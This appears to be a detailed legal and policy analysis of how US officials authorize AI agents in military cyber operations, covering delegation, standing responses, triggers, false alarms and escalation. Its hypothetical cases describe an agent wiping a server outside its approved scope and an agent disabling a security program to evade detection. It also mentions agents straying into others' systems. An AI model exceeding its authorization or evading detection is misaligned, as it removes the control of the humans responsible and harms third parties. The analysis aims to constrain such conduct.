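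An AI agent sent to spy could cross into covert action in a different way. Activities whose primary purpose is to collect intelligence are not covert action, even if the same access could later support an attack. Once someone decides to cause an effect, though, another exception has to apply. Human operators usually make that decision at an identifiable moment. But suppose an intelligence agency instructs an AI agent to keep its access to a foreign ministry's network, and the agent shuts down a security program that is about to detect it. The agency might defend this under the statute's exception for traditional activities that maintain operational security. That defense would be weaker if the agent shut down the ministry's whole network to cover its tracks.

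The military exception would be hard to claim for a CIA agent. Cyber Command could use section 394, but only if the President or Secretary had authorized the effect as well as the spying.

The Secretary can reduce these risks by approving a broader category of targets, so that more of the agent's likely choices fall inside it. Section 394 sets no minimum level of detail, so a broader approval would probably be legally sufficient. But at some point, the approval becomes so broad that it is a formality. For example, an order to disrupt a group "by whatever means the agent selects" would reflect very little of the Secretary's judgment.

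### Whether software can hold delegated authority

One view is that an AI agent is only an instrument of the person who launched it, so asking what authority it holds is confused. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* describes autonomous weapons as tools, like any other weaponry. A torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship holds no authority, and the decision to attack belongs to whoever fired it. An advantage of this view is that a person can still be blamed for the attack.

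Deeks's *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (Lieber Institute, 2020) gives this view some support. It suggests that autonomy may move important legal and military decisions from the field to headquarters, where people make them while developing the tool. If so, an agent could leave less to chance than a human team would. This is probably true of software that follows fixed rules, but much less so of an agent built on a language model.

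The opposing view is that choosing a target is a decision, so letting software choose one effectively delegates that decision. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, an interview about a 2024 paper, Deeks considers whether autonomous self-defense might be a national security delegation to a machine instead of a military official. One of her examples is a cyber system that responds to attacks on military installations by triggering implants already placed in the attacker's systems, causing physical damage. People chose where to put the implants, but the machine determines whether an attack is happening and whether to respond. Giving a general the power to make those decisions would clearly be delegation. Deeks claims only that autonomy "may effectively constitute" a delegation, and she is discussing the decision to start using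 force, which is usually a much bigger decision than adding one server to an approved operation.

The statutes offer some support to each side. Section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code limits the President's delegations to department heads and Senate-confirmed officials, which excludes software. Section 303 defines a "function" to include "discretion", so a critic could argue that Congress meant to regulate exactly this freedom to choose. But these sections cover only the President's own delegations. Below that level, the Secretary can act through persons in the department or through its organizations, and an AI agent is not obviously a person or an organization.

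Supporters of the instrument view can reply that a Cyber Command mission team is an organization of the department, and that the team holds the authority while the agent is part of its equipment. This argument is good when the team can watch the agent and stop it, but less convincing when the agent is on an air-gapped network and the team will have no further contact with it.

The government has a strong reason to view the agent as an instrument rather than a delegate. Calling it a delegate would mainly invite the objection that the delegation was invalid and the operation therefore unauthorized. The label would not excuse anyone, because the President and the Secretary remain responsible for what they delegate under these statutes.

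Scholarship on military command offers support both for and against delegating targeting decisions to an AI agent. *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* expects that large wars will push cyber capabilities down to tactical units, with less legal support than commanders have now. If a captain with no lawyer nearby can choose a target, one could ask why a well-tested agent cannot. One answer is that the captain can refuse an unlawful order and face a court-martial for a reckless choice. Deeks's *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* warns that even human delegates may misread what their superior wanted, and that junior officials tend to be less sensitive to wider foreign policy concerns. An agent working from a short written goal is likely to have both problems.

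It is unclear whether any court has ruled on this. A case would be hard to bring because the operations are secret and the owner of a wiped server may never find out who wiped it. For now, the instrument view probably fits the statutes better, but it becomes a less accurate description of what happens as the order gets vaguer.

### A server that nobody listed

Suppose a hostile group has been attacking American ports, and the Secretary approves an operation to wipe its servers, twelve of which analysts have identified. The order passes through the commander of Cyber Command to a mission team, where an operator launches an AI agent on Monday evening. At three the next morning, the agent finds a thirteenth server, in a rented data center, that exchanges data with the other twelve, and wipes it four seconds later. Who decided to attack that server depends mostly on how the Secretary described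 the targets in the order.

| Targets in the order | Is the thirteenth server covered? | Who chose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve listed servers | No | Nobody with the authority to do so |
| Any server running the group's own control program | Yes, if the program is on it | The Secretary, in advance |
| Any server that supports the group | People could disagree | In practice, the agent |

Under the first order, the agent has exceeded its approved scope. The operator launched it, but she had no authority to add a target and did not try to.

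The second order is like an instruction to sink any submarine of a particular navy in a particular stretch of sea. The Secretary has made the decision, and the agent only checks a fact. The agent could get that fact wrong and, for instance, wipe the server of a security researcher who keeps a copy of the program to study it. That would still be a mistake in applying the Secretary's decision, and human analysts make similar mistakes.

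The third order is the troubling one because the agent decides in four seconds whether a server supports the group, a question on which reasonable officials would disagree. The server might hold the group's stolen files, process its payments, or host a public forum where some of its members chat. The decision is formally the Secretary's, but no person actually made it, and the developers who shaped how the agent interprets a word like "supports" may have had more influence over it than anyone in the chain of command.

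A planner can test an order by imagining that someone shows the Secretary the thirteenth server the day before the operation. If the Secretary could tell from the order whether the server was covered, the agent is carrying out a human decision. If not, the order has left a decision open, and someone in the chain should make it. Legal review also depends on a precise order. A Department of Defense speech to Cyber Command's legal conference described the domestic and international law that the department's lawyers consider when they review operations. They can apply that law to twelve known servers or to a precise description of a thirteenth, but they can hardly apply it to a word that the agent will interpret later.

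## Choosing what to approve in advance

An official who writes a precise order still has to decide whether one signature should cover a single action, an operation, a whole campaign, or a standing response that an AI agent carries out whenever certain conditions are met. A broader approval saves more time, but the official knows less about what people or agents will do under it.

### Four forms of approval

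Suppose the target is again the group that has been attacking American ports.

| Form of approval | What the official knows when signing | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | The server, the tool and what the agent has found so far | Which action to propose next |
| Each operation | The twelve servers, the intended effect and the main risks | The route, the tools and the order of the steps |
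| A campaign under one concept of operations | The group, the kinds of server that count and the dates | Which servers to attack, when and how |
| A standing response | What would have to happen, and what the agent may then do | Whether it has happened, and who is responsible |

Approving each action separately lets the official decide with the latest information. But when an agent proposes hundreds of actions an hour, the official will start to approve them without reading. Burak Oktenli described another weakness in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point: an agent's steps can each look harmless while the sequence does serious damage. An official might approve a scan, a login and a change to a settings file without realizing that together they will shut down a port's fuel pumps. So even an official who approves single actions needs to see the plan behind them.

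Officials use the concept of operations to approve each operation individually. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) notes that the August 2026 memorandum on private companies also requires written government approval every time. This lets the official weigh one effect against its risks and gives other agencies a chance to object. But an approved operation can still go wrong in a way that nobody described in the plan. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes Edward Snowden as saying that National Security Agency (NSA) hackers tried in 2012 to install spying software on a core router in Syria so they could read email, but accidentally broke the router and cut the country off from the internet. Snowden heard this from an intelligence officer, so the account is secondhand.

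A campaign approval lets an agent follow the group as it moves to new servers. If each move needed a separate approval that took ten days, and the group moved every few days, the approvals would always come too late. The law already recognizes approval on this scale. Under section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a secret cyber operation can be part of a larger military plan that the President or the Secretary of Defense approved "in anticipation of hostilities".

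The danger is that an approval stays in force after the situation changes. For instance, the group might move its files to a large cloud company, where an attack would affect thousands of other customers. Novotny, Cyber Command's first AI officer, told a panel that existing military rules deal with the risk to civilians. If the command trained a model to hack an entire country, Novotny said, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on", according to Axios. That knowledge helps, but a hospital may depend on a server that planners haven't linked to it.

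A standing response is the fastest form to carry out, and officials can take weeks to write it beforehand. But when they sign it, they don't know when the agent will act or, in some versions, against whom. The Army is moving towards this form on its own networks. In August 2026 Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, described Project Griffin, which would let detection agents respond to attacks together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". He acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*.

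Officials can combine these forms. A commander could give an agent standing approval to disconnect infected machines at home while the Secretary approves each attack abroad. According to DefenseScoop, Lieutenant General Eubank said his Army Cyber Command staff meet daily to set limits for their agents, and ask whether each risk is one "that a human should be answering" or one an agent can answer.

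The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project could fit more than one form of approval. A document that Biddle obtained describes agents capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". If people identify the targets before launch, the Secretary could approve the attack as a single operation. If the agent identifies them, the Secretary would be approving something closer to a campaign or a standing response, and planners should make that clear in the request.

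### Emergency actions under PPD-20

The most detailed public rules for an emergency cyber operation come from President Obama's 2012 directive, PPD-20. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, as the leaked text is titled, let the Secretary of Defense act against an imminent or ongoing attack if there was no time to get the President's approval. The Secretary had to determine that:

- the action was necessary to prevent imminent loss of life, or significant damage with lasting national impact on essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions
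- network defense or law enforcement would not be enough, or would come too late
- the action was unlikely to cause deaths, retaliation or other "significant consequences"
- the action would be nonlethal in intent, and no larger or longer than necessary

The Secretary also had to coordinate with other agencies when practicable and report to the President as soon as feasible. The Congressional Research Service (2023) says PPD-20 granted no new authorities, but the directive lists this emergency power as an exception.

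These conditions limit an official's judgment without replacing it. An agent can check whether an intruder is deleting files but not whether a foreign government will retaliate, which is a political forecast. A planner who wants to automate a response to the intruder therefore needs an official to make that forecast beforehand, for a particular target and effect.

A lesser-known part of the directive came closer to a standing response. It told agencies to write criteria and procedures for responding to persistent malicious activity, and the President would have approved these rather than each operation. The responses had to use the minimum action needed and be unlikely to have significant consequences. These provisions lapsed with PPD-20 in 2018, and the public can't tell whether NSPM-13 has equivalents.

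### Self-defense under the rules of engagement

The military has a much older form of standing approval in its rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fight. The Secretary of Defense approves a standing set for all US forces. The current version dates from 2005 and is mostly classified, but the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for military lawyers, explains the public parts.

Unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a "hostile act", meaning an attack or other use of force, or "hostile intent", meaning the threat of imminent force. People at any level can decide whether force is imminent, based on everything they know at the time. The response can be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is needed to respond decisively. Forces should try to calm the situation if they have time.

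This approval is very broad, and thousands of commanders hold it. It works partly because a ship's crew can often see where a missile is coming from, and shooting it down harms nobody else. A cyberattack, however, may arrive from a stranger's hijacked computer. Following the instruction to consider all the known facts also requires someone who can notice an unexpected one.

The rules also include a form of approval that would be easier to translate into software. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, US units can attack it without waiting for it to act. The handbook describes this as a shift from conduct to status. An order to wipe any server running the group's control program also relies on status, which can go out of date. If the police seized such a server last week, wiping it would only destroy evidence.

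Forces need permission to use some weapons and tactics, which the President, the Secretary and the combatant commanders reserve. Commanders can generally use any other available weapon or tactic. This default suits people with a familiar set of weapons much better than it suits an AI agent, which may come up with a method that nobody thought to restrict. For agents, it would be safer to list the permitted effects and forbid the rest.

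Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber policy official, has said the department must write rules of engagement for AI before fully deploying it. She also expects the technology to arrive long before the policy does, according to GovCIO Media's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Seeks to ‘Deny Adversaries Freedom of Maneuver’*.

### Section 1642 and the four named states

Congress wrote its own conditional approval into section 1642 of the 2019 defense act. It applies when Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks, including attempts to influence American elections, according to a summary from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The National Command Authority (the President and the Secretary of Defense) may then direct Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional action" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks.

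Naming the four states narrows the list of possible enemies, but officials still have to decide which of them is responsible for a given attack. They also have to decide that a campaign exists by finding a pattern across many incidents, which software can't do after watching one intrusion for four seconds. The section therefore supports approving a campaign against one of these states much better than approving an agent that reacts to a single event.

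The section also leaves "proportional" undefined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others* noted at the time that the negotiators' report did not specify the outcomes they wanted or address unintended consequences. Anyone writing an order for an AI agent would have to do both.

### Nuclear weapons in the 1950s

Presidents have authorized the use of nuclear weapons in advance, which is far more dangerous than authorizing cyberattacks. The draft in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) left it to the President to determine any advance authorization. Eisenhower approved guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions for commanders in late 1959, and Johnson approved nearly identical instructions in 1964.

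The instructions gave commanders more freedom where a mistake would do less harm, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtained many of the documents. Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the President against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States or its forces abroad, a commander had to "make every effort" to reach the President before responding, as far as the survival of his command allowed. A commander overseas who couldn't reach the President could strike the forces attacking him, but could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. Eisenhower also didn't want anyone to delegate the authority further without specific presidential approval.

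Similar limits would make sense for an AI agent. It could have wide freedom on the military's own network and much less on a foreign server. If it could act abroad at all, it might be allowed to stop the machine sending the attack but never to interfere with the enemy's other systems. That would make it harder for a small incident to escalate.

The instructions' rule for broken communications is a worse model for software. In *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, parts of which are still secret, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the commander to use all available means to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could assume there had been an attack only after establishing that communications were impossible. Silence therefore counted in favor of action, although something other than an attack can also break communications. An agent on an air-gapped network is always out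 of contact, so it can't treat silence as a sign of attack. Oktenli recommends the opposite default for autonomous systems, that they abort if authorization doesn't arrive in time. The memorandum also limited retaliation to the enemy identified as responsible and required the commander to warn crews that he might recall them, but nobody could recall an agent that had lost contact.

No commander ever used this authority, so the arrangement's record is weak evidence that it was safe. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes war plans involving thousands of air-defense weapons, and the detailed instructions might have contained gaps that gave commanders more leeway than Eisenhower intended.

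### MonsterMind

The closest known precedent for a machine-speed attack is MonsterMind, an NSA program Snowden described to Wired in 2014. The software would look for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the country. It would then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", according to the passage Schneier quotes.

Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries and can fake its source. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also objected that the software would have to inspect practically all private communications entering the United States from abroad. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* reports that the NSA declined to comment.

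The public does not know whether the NSA finished the program or what firing back would have involved. MonsterMind is therefore evidence that the idea of automatic retaliation is at least twelve years old, but not that automatic retaliation works. Snowden's hospital example is still a good test for any newer proposal.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is the set of conditions that must hold before a standing response begins. A well-written one covers detection, attribution, necessity, proportionality and expiry. Here is a hypothetical order for the military logistics network from the earlier example:

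> The agent may shut down the control program on a server once if all three conditions are met: an intruder is deleting records in the logistics network using commands sent from that server, analysts have confirmed within the past seven days that the group controls the server, and disconnecting the infected machines has not stopped the deletions after 30 seconds. This order ends after 30 days.

**Detection** means establishing that an attack is happening. In this case the sign is deleted records, which software can detect quickly, but an administrator's clean-up script might look similar.

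**Attribution** means establishing who is responsible. The order leaves most of this to analysts, and the agent only compares the server with their list.

**Necessity** means that nothing milder would work. The 30 seconds give the defenders' own measures a chance to work first, much as PPD-20 required. Some records will be lost in that time, but the delay will often make an attack abroad unnecessary.

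**Proportionality** means keeping the response in line with the threat. The Secretary has decided in advance what is proportionate by allowing only one effect on one program. An order that allowed "proportionate measures" would leave the agent to decide which measures were proportionate.

**Expiry** applies to the evidence as well as the order. Even a week may be too long, because a group can give up a rented server on Monday and a dentist's office can be using it by Friday. The word "once" also ends the agent's authority after a single response.

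Whether software can reliably enforce such an order is a separate problem.

### Why attribution is the weak part

Defenders detect an attack on their own network, which they can see well, but to attribute it they need information about computers that belong to other people. The agent may learn in seconds which machine sent the commands, but investigators may need days to learn who owns that machine and who was controlling it. These are often different people, because attackers tend to work through hijacked computers. PPD-20 required "all reasonable efforts" to identify the adversary, the owners and locations of the targets, and anyone else the operation could affect, but an agent with ten seconds to act could make very few such efforts.

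With AI agents, Baldoni argues, investigators must also work out whether someone ordered the harmful behavior, or whether an agent acted unexpectedly, malfunctioned or fell under someone else's control. If a company's test agent strayed into a military network, as agents have strayed into Hugging Face's systems, it might meet all the conditions for detection, but a counterattack on the company would be a serious mistake.

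An enemy could also trigger the response on purpose. For example, a hostile state could hijack a server at a Japanese hospital and use it to attack a US network. An automatic counterattack would damage the hospital, embarrass the United States and strain an alliance, all with little effort from the hostile state. The state might instead provoke a response to study it, because each response could reveal a tool or a route into its networks that Cyber Command had spent months preparing.

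Keeping the trigger secret helps only for a while, because an enemy can try small intrusions and note which ones get a response. It can then stay just below the threshold or cross it at a convenient moment. False flags fool human defenders too, but people can become suspicious when an attack seems too easy to trace.

The hypothetical order addresses this by having analysts attribute servers before an attack. An attack through the Japanese hospital's server would trigger no automatic response, because that server isn't on the analysts' list. The order does nothing about most new attacks, but that is probably an acceptable tradeoff.

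### How false alarms add up

Even when a detector is very accurate, most of its alerts can be false if real attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a network has a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are real attacks. The detector catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the harmless events.

The detector therefore catches 9.9 attacks a day on average. It also flags 0.01 percent of the 999,990 harmless events, or about 100 a day. If every alarm set off a counterattack, about ten in eleven counterattacks would be mistakes.

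A second condition can change this a lot, depending on what it is. The table shows three possibilities, again with invented numbers.

| Trigger | True triggers a day | False triggers a day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Plus a check on separate evidence, which 95% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms pass | 9.4 | 1 | 90% |
| Plus a check on similar evidence, which 95% of real attacks and 50% of false alarms pass | 9.4 | 50 | 16% |
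| Plus a list of confirmed hostile servers, which 30% of real attacks and 0.01% of false alarms match | 3.0 | 0.01 | 99.7% |

The second condition helps most when it relies on different evidence from the first. If the detector and the check both rely on the sender's address, the same event will often cause both to err. Planners who multiply the two error rates as if they were independent will then make the trigger look much safer than it is.

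Whether 90 percent is good enough depends on the response. One mistake a day is tolerable if the agent disconnects a machine that an administrator can reconnect. The same error rate would be terrible if the agent attacked foreign computers, because it would hit about 365 innocent targets a year. Using the list of confirmed servers, the agent would make a mistake about once every 100 days, but people would have to handle roughly seven of the ten daily attacks.

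The second condition could also be an analyst's approval. If an analyst needs ten minutes to review each alarm, the detector alone would create about 18 hours of work a day. Screening the alarms with a good automatic check first would cut that to less than two hours. Better software can therefore make human approval more practical, as long as the attack leaves ten minutes for the review.

These figures count a trigger as true whenever a real attack is under way. An agent could still respond to a real attack by attacking the wrong computer, so the share of correct counterattacks would be lower.

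### When both sides automate

A standing response that works well against human attackers may work badly against another standing response. Suppose two countries' agents answer each other, and each response is 20 percent stronger than the last. This could happen because the rules allow it, as US self-defense rules do, or because each agent slightly overestimates the damage to its own side. After 20 responses, the attacks would be 38 times as strong as the first. At ten seconds per response, that would take just over three minutes. If each response were 20 percent weaker instead, the attacks would fall to about 1 percent of their original strength after 20 responses.

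*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this kind of feedback to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. The comparison is useful, but nobody in a conflict can halt both sides' agents the way a stock exchange can halt all trading. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI-enabled activity below the level of war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the most extreme version, in which automated defense policies overreact to small violations until a global war kills almost everyone. This scenario is not a forecast, and it mostly involves armed drones.

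The Cipher Brief suggests that the time for de-escalation could shrink "from hours to milliseconds". This seems too pessimistic for most cyber operations, because only agents that already have access to their targets could respond that fast, though major powers may well have such access in some places.

Kraprayoon and Ee observe that decades of offensive cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, and they doubt that autonomous agents will change this. But they attribute this record partly to human operators, who calibrated the attacks and could pause or abort them. A standing response removes that human control. Kraprayoon and Ee worry most about an operation that spreads too far, or that a nuclear power mistakes for an attack on its nuclear command systems.

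Letting the agent choose how strongly to respond would also be risky. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which AI models in military planning scenarios tended to recommend preemptive strikes and rapid escalation. Newer models may behave differently, but the Secretary doesn't need to know whether they do if the order fixes the effect.

Allowing only one response, as in the hypothetical order, stops the feedback loop even if the other side's agent keeps going. An enemy could use up that response with a minor attack before the main one. Cyber Command would then have to rely on its ordinary defenses and a person's decision, which is no worse than having no standing response.

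### Whether to sign a standing order

The best argument for a standing order is that without one, a person may make a bad decision. If an attack starts at three in the morning, a tired duty officer might have four minutes to decide whether to act against a server that lawyers, intelligence analysts and diplomats could have discussed for weeks. A careful order would reflect that discussion. It would also record the Secretary's decision so that others could criticize it afterward, and it could cover many attacks at once.

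Baldoni wants governments to pre-authorize defensive steps such as blocking connections and isolating systems. He excludes entering an adversary's or a third country's systems, which he thinks requires government authorization. He doesn't discuss whether a standing order signed by the Secretary would count as that authorization.

The best argument against standing orders for foreign targets is that the right response depends on circumstances no trigger covers. An order that the Secretary signs in a quiet June might set off a counterattack in December, an hour before the President is due to sign a ceasefire with the target country. The agent could correctly identify the attack, the server and the attacker, and the counterattack could still be a disaster. The order could require the agent to check for peace talks, but nobody can list every such circumstance in advance.

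This objection is weaker if the order lasts for hours instead of months. The Secretary could approve the target and the effect in advance, but require a senior commander to switch the response on for one twelve-hour shift at a time. Before each shift, the commander would confirm that the server still belonged to the group and ask whether anything had changed in Washington. The agent could still act in seconds, and the approval would rest on facts at most twelve hours old. If no commander is willing to switch the response on, that is a good reason not to have the standing order.

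## Deciding how far down the chain of command approval should sit

If the Secretary of Defense writes a standing response and a commander switches it on each night, two levels of command share one approval. It is less clear how much lower the approval could go. Autonomy pushes some decisions down the chain of command because a fast agent can't wait for a busy Secretary, but agents also give senior officials new ways to keep control.

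### What each level knows

Suppose Cyber Command wants to disable a server that a militia uses to pay its fighters, and the server belongs to a phone company in a friendly country. Each person in the chain of command could know a reason to stop the operation.

| Level | Best placed to know about | A fact that might stop this operation |
|---|---|---|
| President | Diplomacy and the risk of retaliation | The friendly country is about to renew an agreement on US bases |
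| Secretary of Defense | Other military plans and other departments' objections | A raid next week depends on the militia suspecting nothing |
| Head of Cyber Command | Intelligence sources | The National Security Agency reads the militia's messages through the same company |
| Component or task force commander | Conflicts between operations | Another team would lose its own access to the company |
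| Team leader | The people and the tools | The tool failed in a rehearsal last week |
| Operator | The network | The server also routes emergency calls |

Nobody listed in the table knows all six facts, so a good approval process has to collect them. In the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, Congress lists four things to estimate when deciding whether a cyber operation is sensitive: collateral effects, intelligence gained or lost, the probability of political retaliation, and the probability of unwanted detection. A team leader can help estimate the collateral effects and the probability of detection. But she can't weigh the loss of an intelligence source she isn't cleared to know about, and she is unlikely to know about the bases.

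The usual argument for delegating downward, that people close to the work understand it best, is weaker when an AI agent does the work. A human operator exploring the phone company's network might notice the emergency calls and stop. If an agent explores it instead, the operator learns about the calls only if the agent recognizes that they matter and reports them, so she may know little more than the Secretary does.

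"Component" covers several different organizations. Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told senators that the Cyber National Mission Force defends the country against foreign hackers, while the Department of War Cyber Defense Command runs and protects the Pentagon's networks. Four headquarters led by the armed services support the other combatant commands. A commander at one of these four headquarters may know a regional war plan in detail but be unaware of a Cyber National Mission Force operation against the same company.

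The Pentagon's cyber policy chief, Katherine Sutton, is outside this chain of command. She can shape the rules for approving an operation but cannot order one. Operational matters stay with the military chain of command, according to her *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026) to the House Armed Services Committee.

### The pressure to move approval down

Speed is the most familiar reason to lower the approval authority, and it is a good one when the time to act is measured in minutes or hours. Suppose approval takes a day from the Secretary, three hours from the head of Cyber Command, 30 minutes from a component commander and five minutes from a team leader. If a target will disappear in an hour, letting the component commander decide makes the operation possible. If it will disappear in ten seconds, even the team leader is too slow, and someone has to decide in advance. The Secretary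 can do that just as well as the team leader, so machine speed is not a good reason to move approval down.

Officials don't always distinguish working faster from delegating approval. In July 2026 Katherine Sutton told a conference that the Pentagon had to move "from human speed to machine speed" (*Remarks of Katherine Sutton*, 2026). Her example was an operator who spends hours or days working out what an alert means. Software that analyzes alerts faster would help that operator regardless of who approves attacks.

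The number of operations is a stronger reason. Sutton said in September that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Lori Reynolds, former head of the Marine Corps' cyber forces, expects AI to strain the military's strategy of constantly confronting hostile hackers. According to Axios, the military built that strategy around a few sophisticated adversaries.

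If the Secretary spends half an hour on each concept of operations, reviewing five a week takes two and a half hours, which is manageable. Reviewing a hundred would take 50 hours, which is too much alongside the Secretary's other duties. Five component commanders could handle 20 each in ten hours a week, but they might decide similar cases differently, with one approving attacks on rented servers and another refusing them. The Secretary could avoid this by approving similar operations together as a campaign, but would then know less about each one.

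For now, the main shortage seems to be of forces and tools. Sutton proposed building more capabilities and did not publicly blame slow approvals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* also doubts that Cyber Command can support a war while speeding up its separate campaigns against hackers. If agents remove that shortage, approvals could become the next bottleneck.

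Agents may also let a small team do what used to take a large one. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen civilians and service members, led by a colonel. By October, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made of agents. A Cyber Protection Team defends networks and traditionally has about 39 people. People still check the agents' work and retrain them, so this doesn't yet show that a dozen people can replace a full team, let alone conduct an attack.

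If small teams do become this capable, an informal safeguard will weaken. A junior commander who wanted to attack a foreign network used to need specialists, tools and computers from elsewhere, and asking for them alerted more senior people. With capable AI agents, a captain might have all of this on a laptop. The level of approval ought to depend on what the operation could do, such as cut off power, regardless of how few people it takes. The captain's new capability is therefore not a reason to give the captain approval authority.

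### Why agents may move control up

The opposite argument is that agents make central control easier because software can be copied. A Secretary who wants a thousand human operators to avoid a certain kind of target has to issue an order, train the operators and hope they all understand it the same way. With agents, headquarters can write the limit once, install it in every copy and change it overnight. Deeks suggests, for similar reasons, that autonomy may move decisions to headquarters.

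Army Cyber Command already works somewhat like this. Lieutenant General Eubank said the command turns what people have learned about securing, defending and attacking networks into guardrails for its agents. As the agents learn, he said, "we open the framework up". A team using one of these agents must stay within the limits the command has set. But Eubank is several steps below the President, so control is centralized only within one component, and other components could set different limits.

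Two newer efforts would move control higher. Sutton described a planned Cyber Innovation Warfare Center, where policy advisers and lawyers would sit with operators and buyers while they develop new tools. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Congress has also told the Secretary to create a team that will write a framework for assessing AI models across the department. If lawyers and policy officials settle more questions during development, commanders in the field will have fewer to answer.

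Central limits have a serious weakness because every copy of an agent shares their mistakes. Suppose the limits require agents to avoid hospitals but identify hospitals from a year-old list of network addresses. Ten human teams would probably make different mistakes, and one might notice the problem and warn the others. But fifty copies of an agent could all attack the same relocated clinic's server, or the servers of fifty different relocated clinics, before anyone checked the list.

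Central limits can also stop a commander from using good local information. A team leader may learn that a permitted target now serves a hospital while headquarters still has the old description. The easiest solution is to let anyone in the chain narrow the limits or stop the agent, but allow only the official who approved the operation, or someone more senior, to widen them. A junior person who is too cautious would sometimes miss an opportunity, but that is usually better than letting a junior person add targets.

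Agents could therefore leave component commanders and team leaders with the least authority in the chain. The Secretary would set the limits, and the agent would make many of the decisions within them that a commander or team leader would once have made. The commander would still decide when to launch and when to stop, but on an air-gapped network, the commander might not be able to stop the agent after launch.

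### What Congress and the Pentagon have done

Little public evidence shows that AI has moved approval up or down the chain of command. Congress requires the Pentagon to conduct a recurring review of the country's cyber posture, which must assess "the need for further delegation" of cyber authorities to the head of Cyber Command. Congress takes the idea seriously enough to require an assessment, but it has not called for more delegation in that requirement, which doesn't mention anyone below the head of Cyber Command. The Pentagon may classify its report, so the public might never learn what it recommends.

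Congress also required the review to examine whether cyber forces can carry out operations in a timely way and how a crisis might escalate, including through war games. Someone who looked only at timeliness would probably recommend more delegation, while looking only at escalation would probably lead them to recommend less.

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. Section 1501 requires the head of Cyber Command to set up new processes for the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out the command's operations, but these processes cover planning and budgets, not approval of attacks. Section 1505 is more useful because it requires tabletop exercises to compare different models of command and control for cyber operations. These exercises could test where approval should sit, for example by giving two groups the same crisis and letting a component commander approve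 attacks in only one group.

Section 1508 bars the use of funds to modify the authorities of the head of Cyber Command, which could be read to block further delegation. A Secretary could reply that letting the commander approve a certain kind of operation uses the Secretary's own power and does not change the commander's statutory authorities. Lawyers would have to settle this before the Secretary signed a broad delegation.

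The Pentagon's new cyber strategy could have clarified how far down the chain of command approval should sit, but it does not seem to be public yet. Officials first said they would finish it during the summer. In September 2026, a month after the memorandum on private companies, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported that three people familiar with the plan expected its release within days. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it. A contractor's job posting mentions an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort but does not describe them.

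Officials have described the strategy's aims in general terms. Sutton promised in June that it would give a "very clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that she wanted it to address the rest of the department as well as cyber specialists. In her April testimony, she said the aim was a force that could offer the President and the Secretary a full range of options. She also promised more options for combatant commanders.

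The head of Indo-Pacific Command could have a finished cyberattack in a war plan and still need the Secretary's signature to launch it. The previews therefore suggest that more commanders will ask for cyberattacks, but not that more of them will be able to approve one. Sutton's testimony suggests the Pentagon wants to use AI to automate lower-risk work first, where the level of approval matters least.

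The restructuring of Cyber Command could also help or hinder delegation. Under a plan called Cyber Command 2.0, the armed services will supply standardized tactical headquarters to support the command's teams, according to its slides. These headquarters could give team leaders better legal and technical advice, making it safer to delegate some decisions to them. They could equally become another office whose approval the teams need.

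The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is less relevant than it sounds. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, announced it on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo calls for the command to start operating by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

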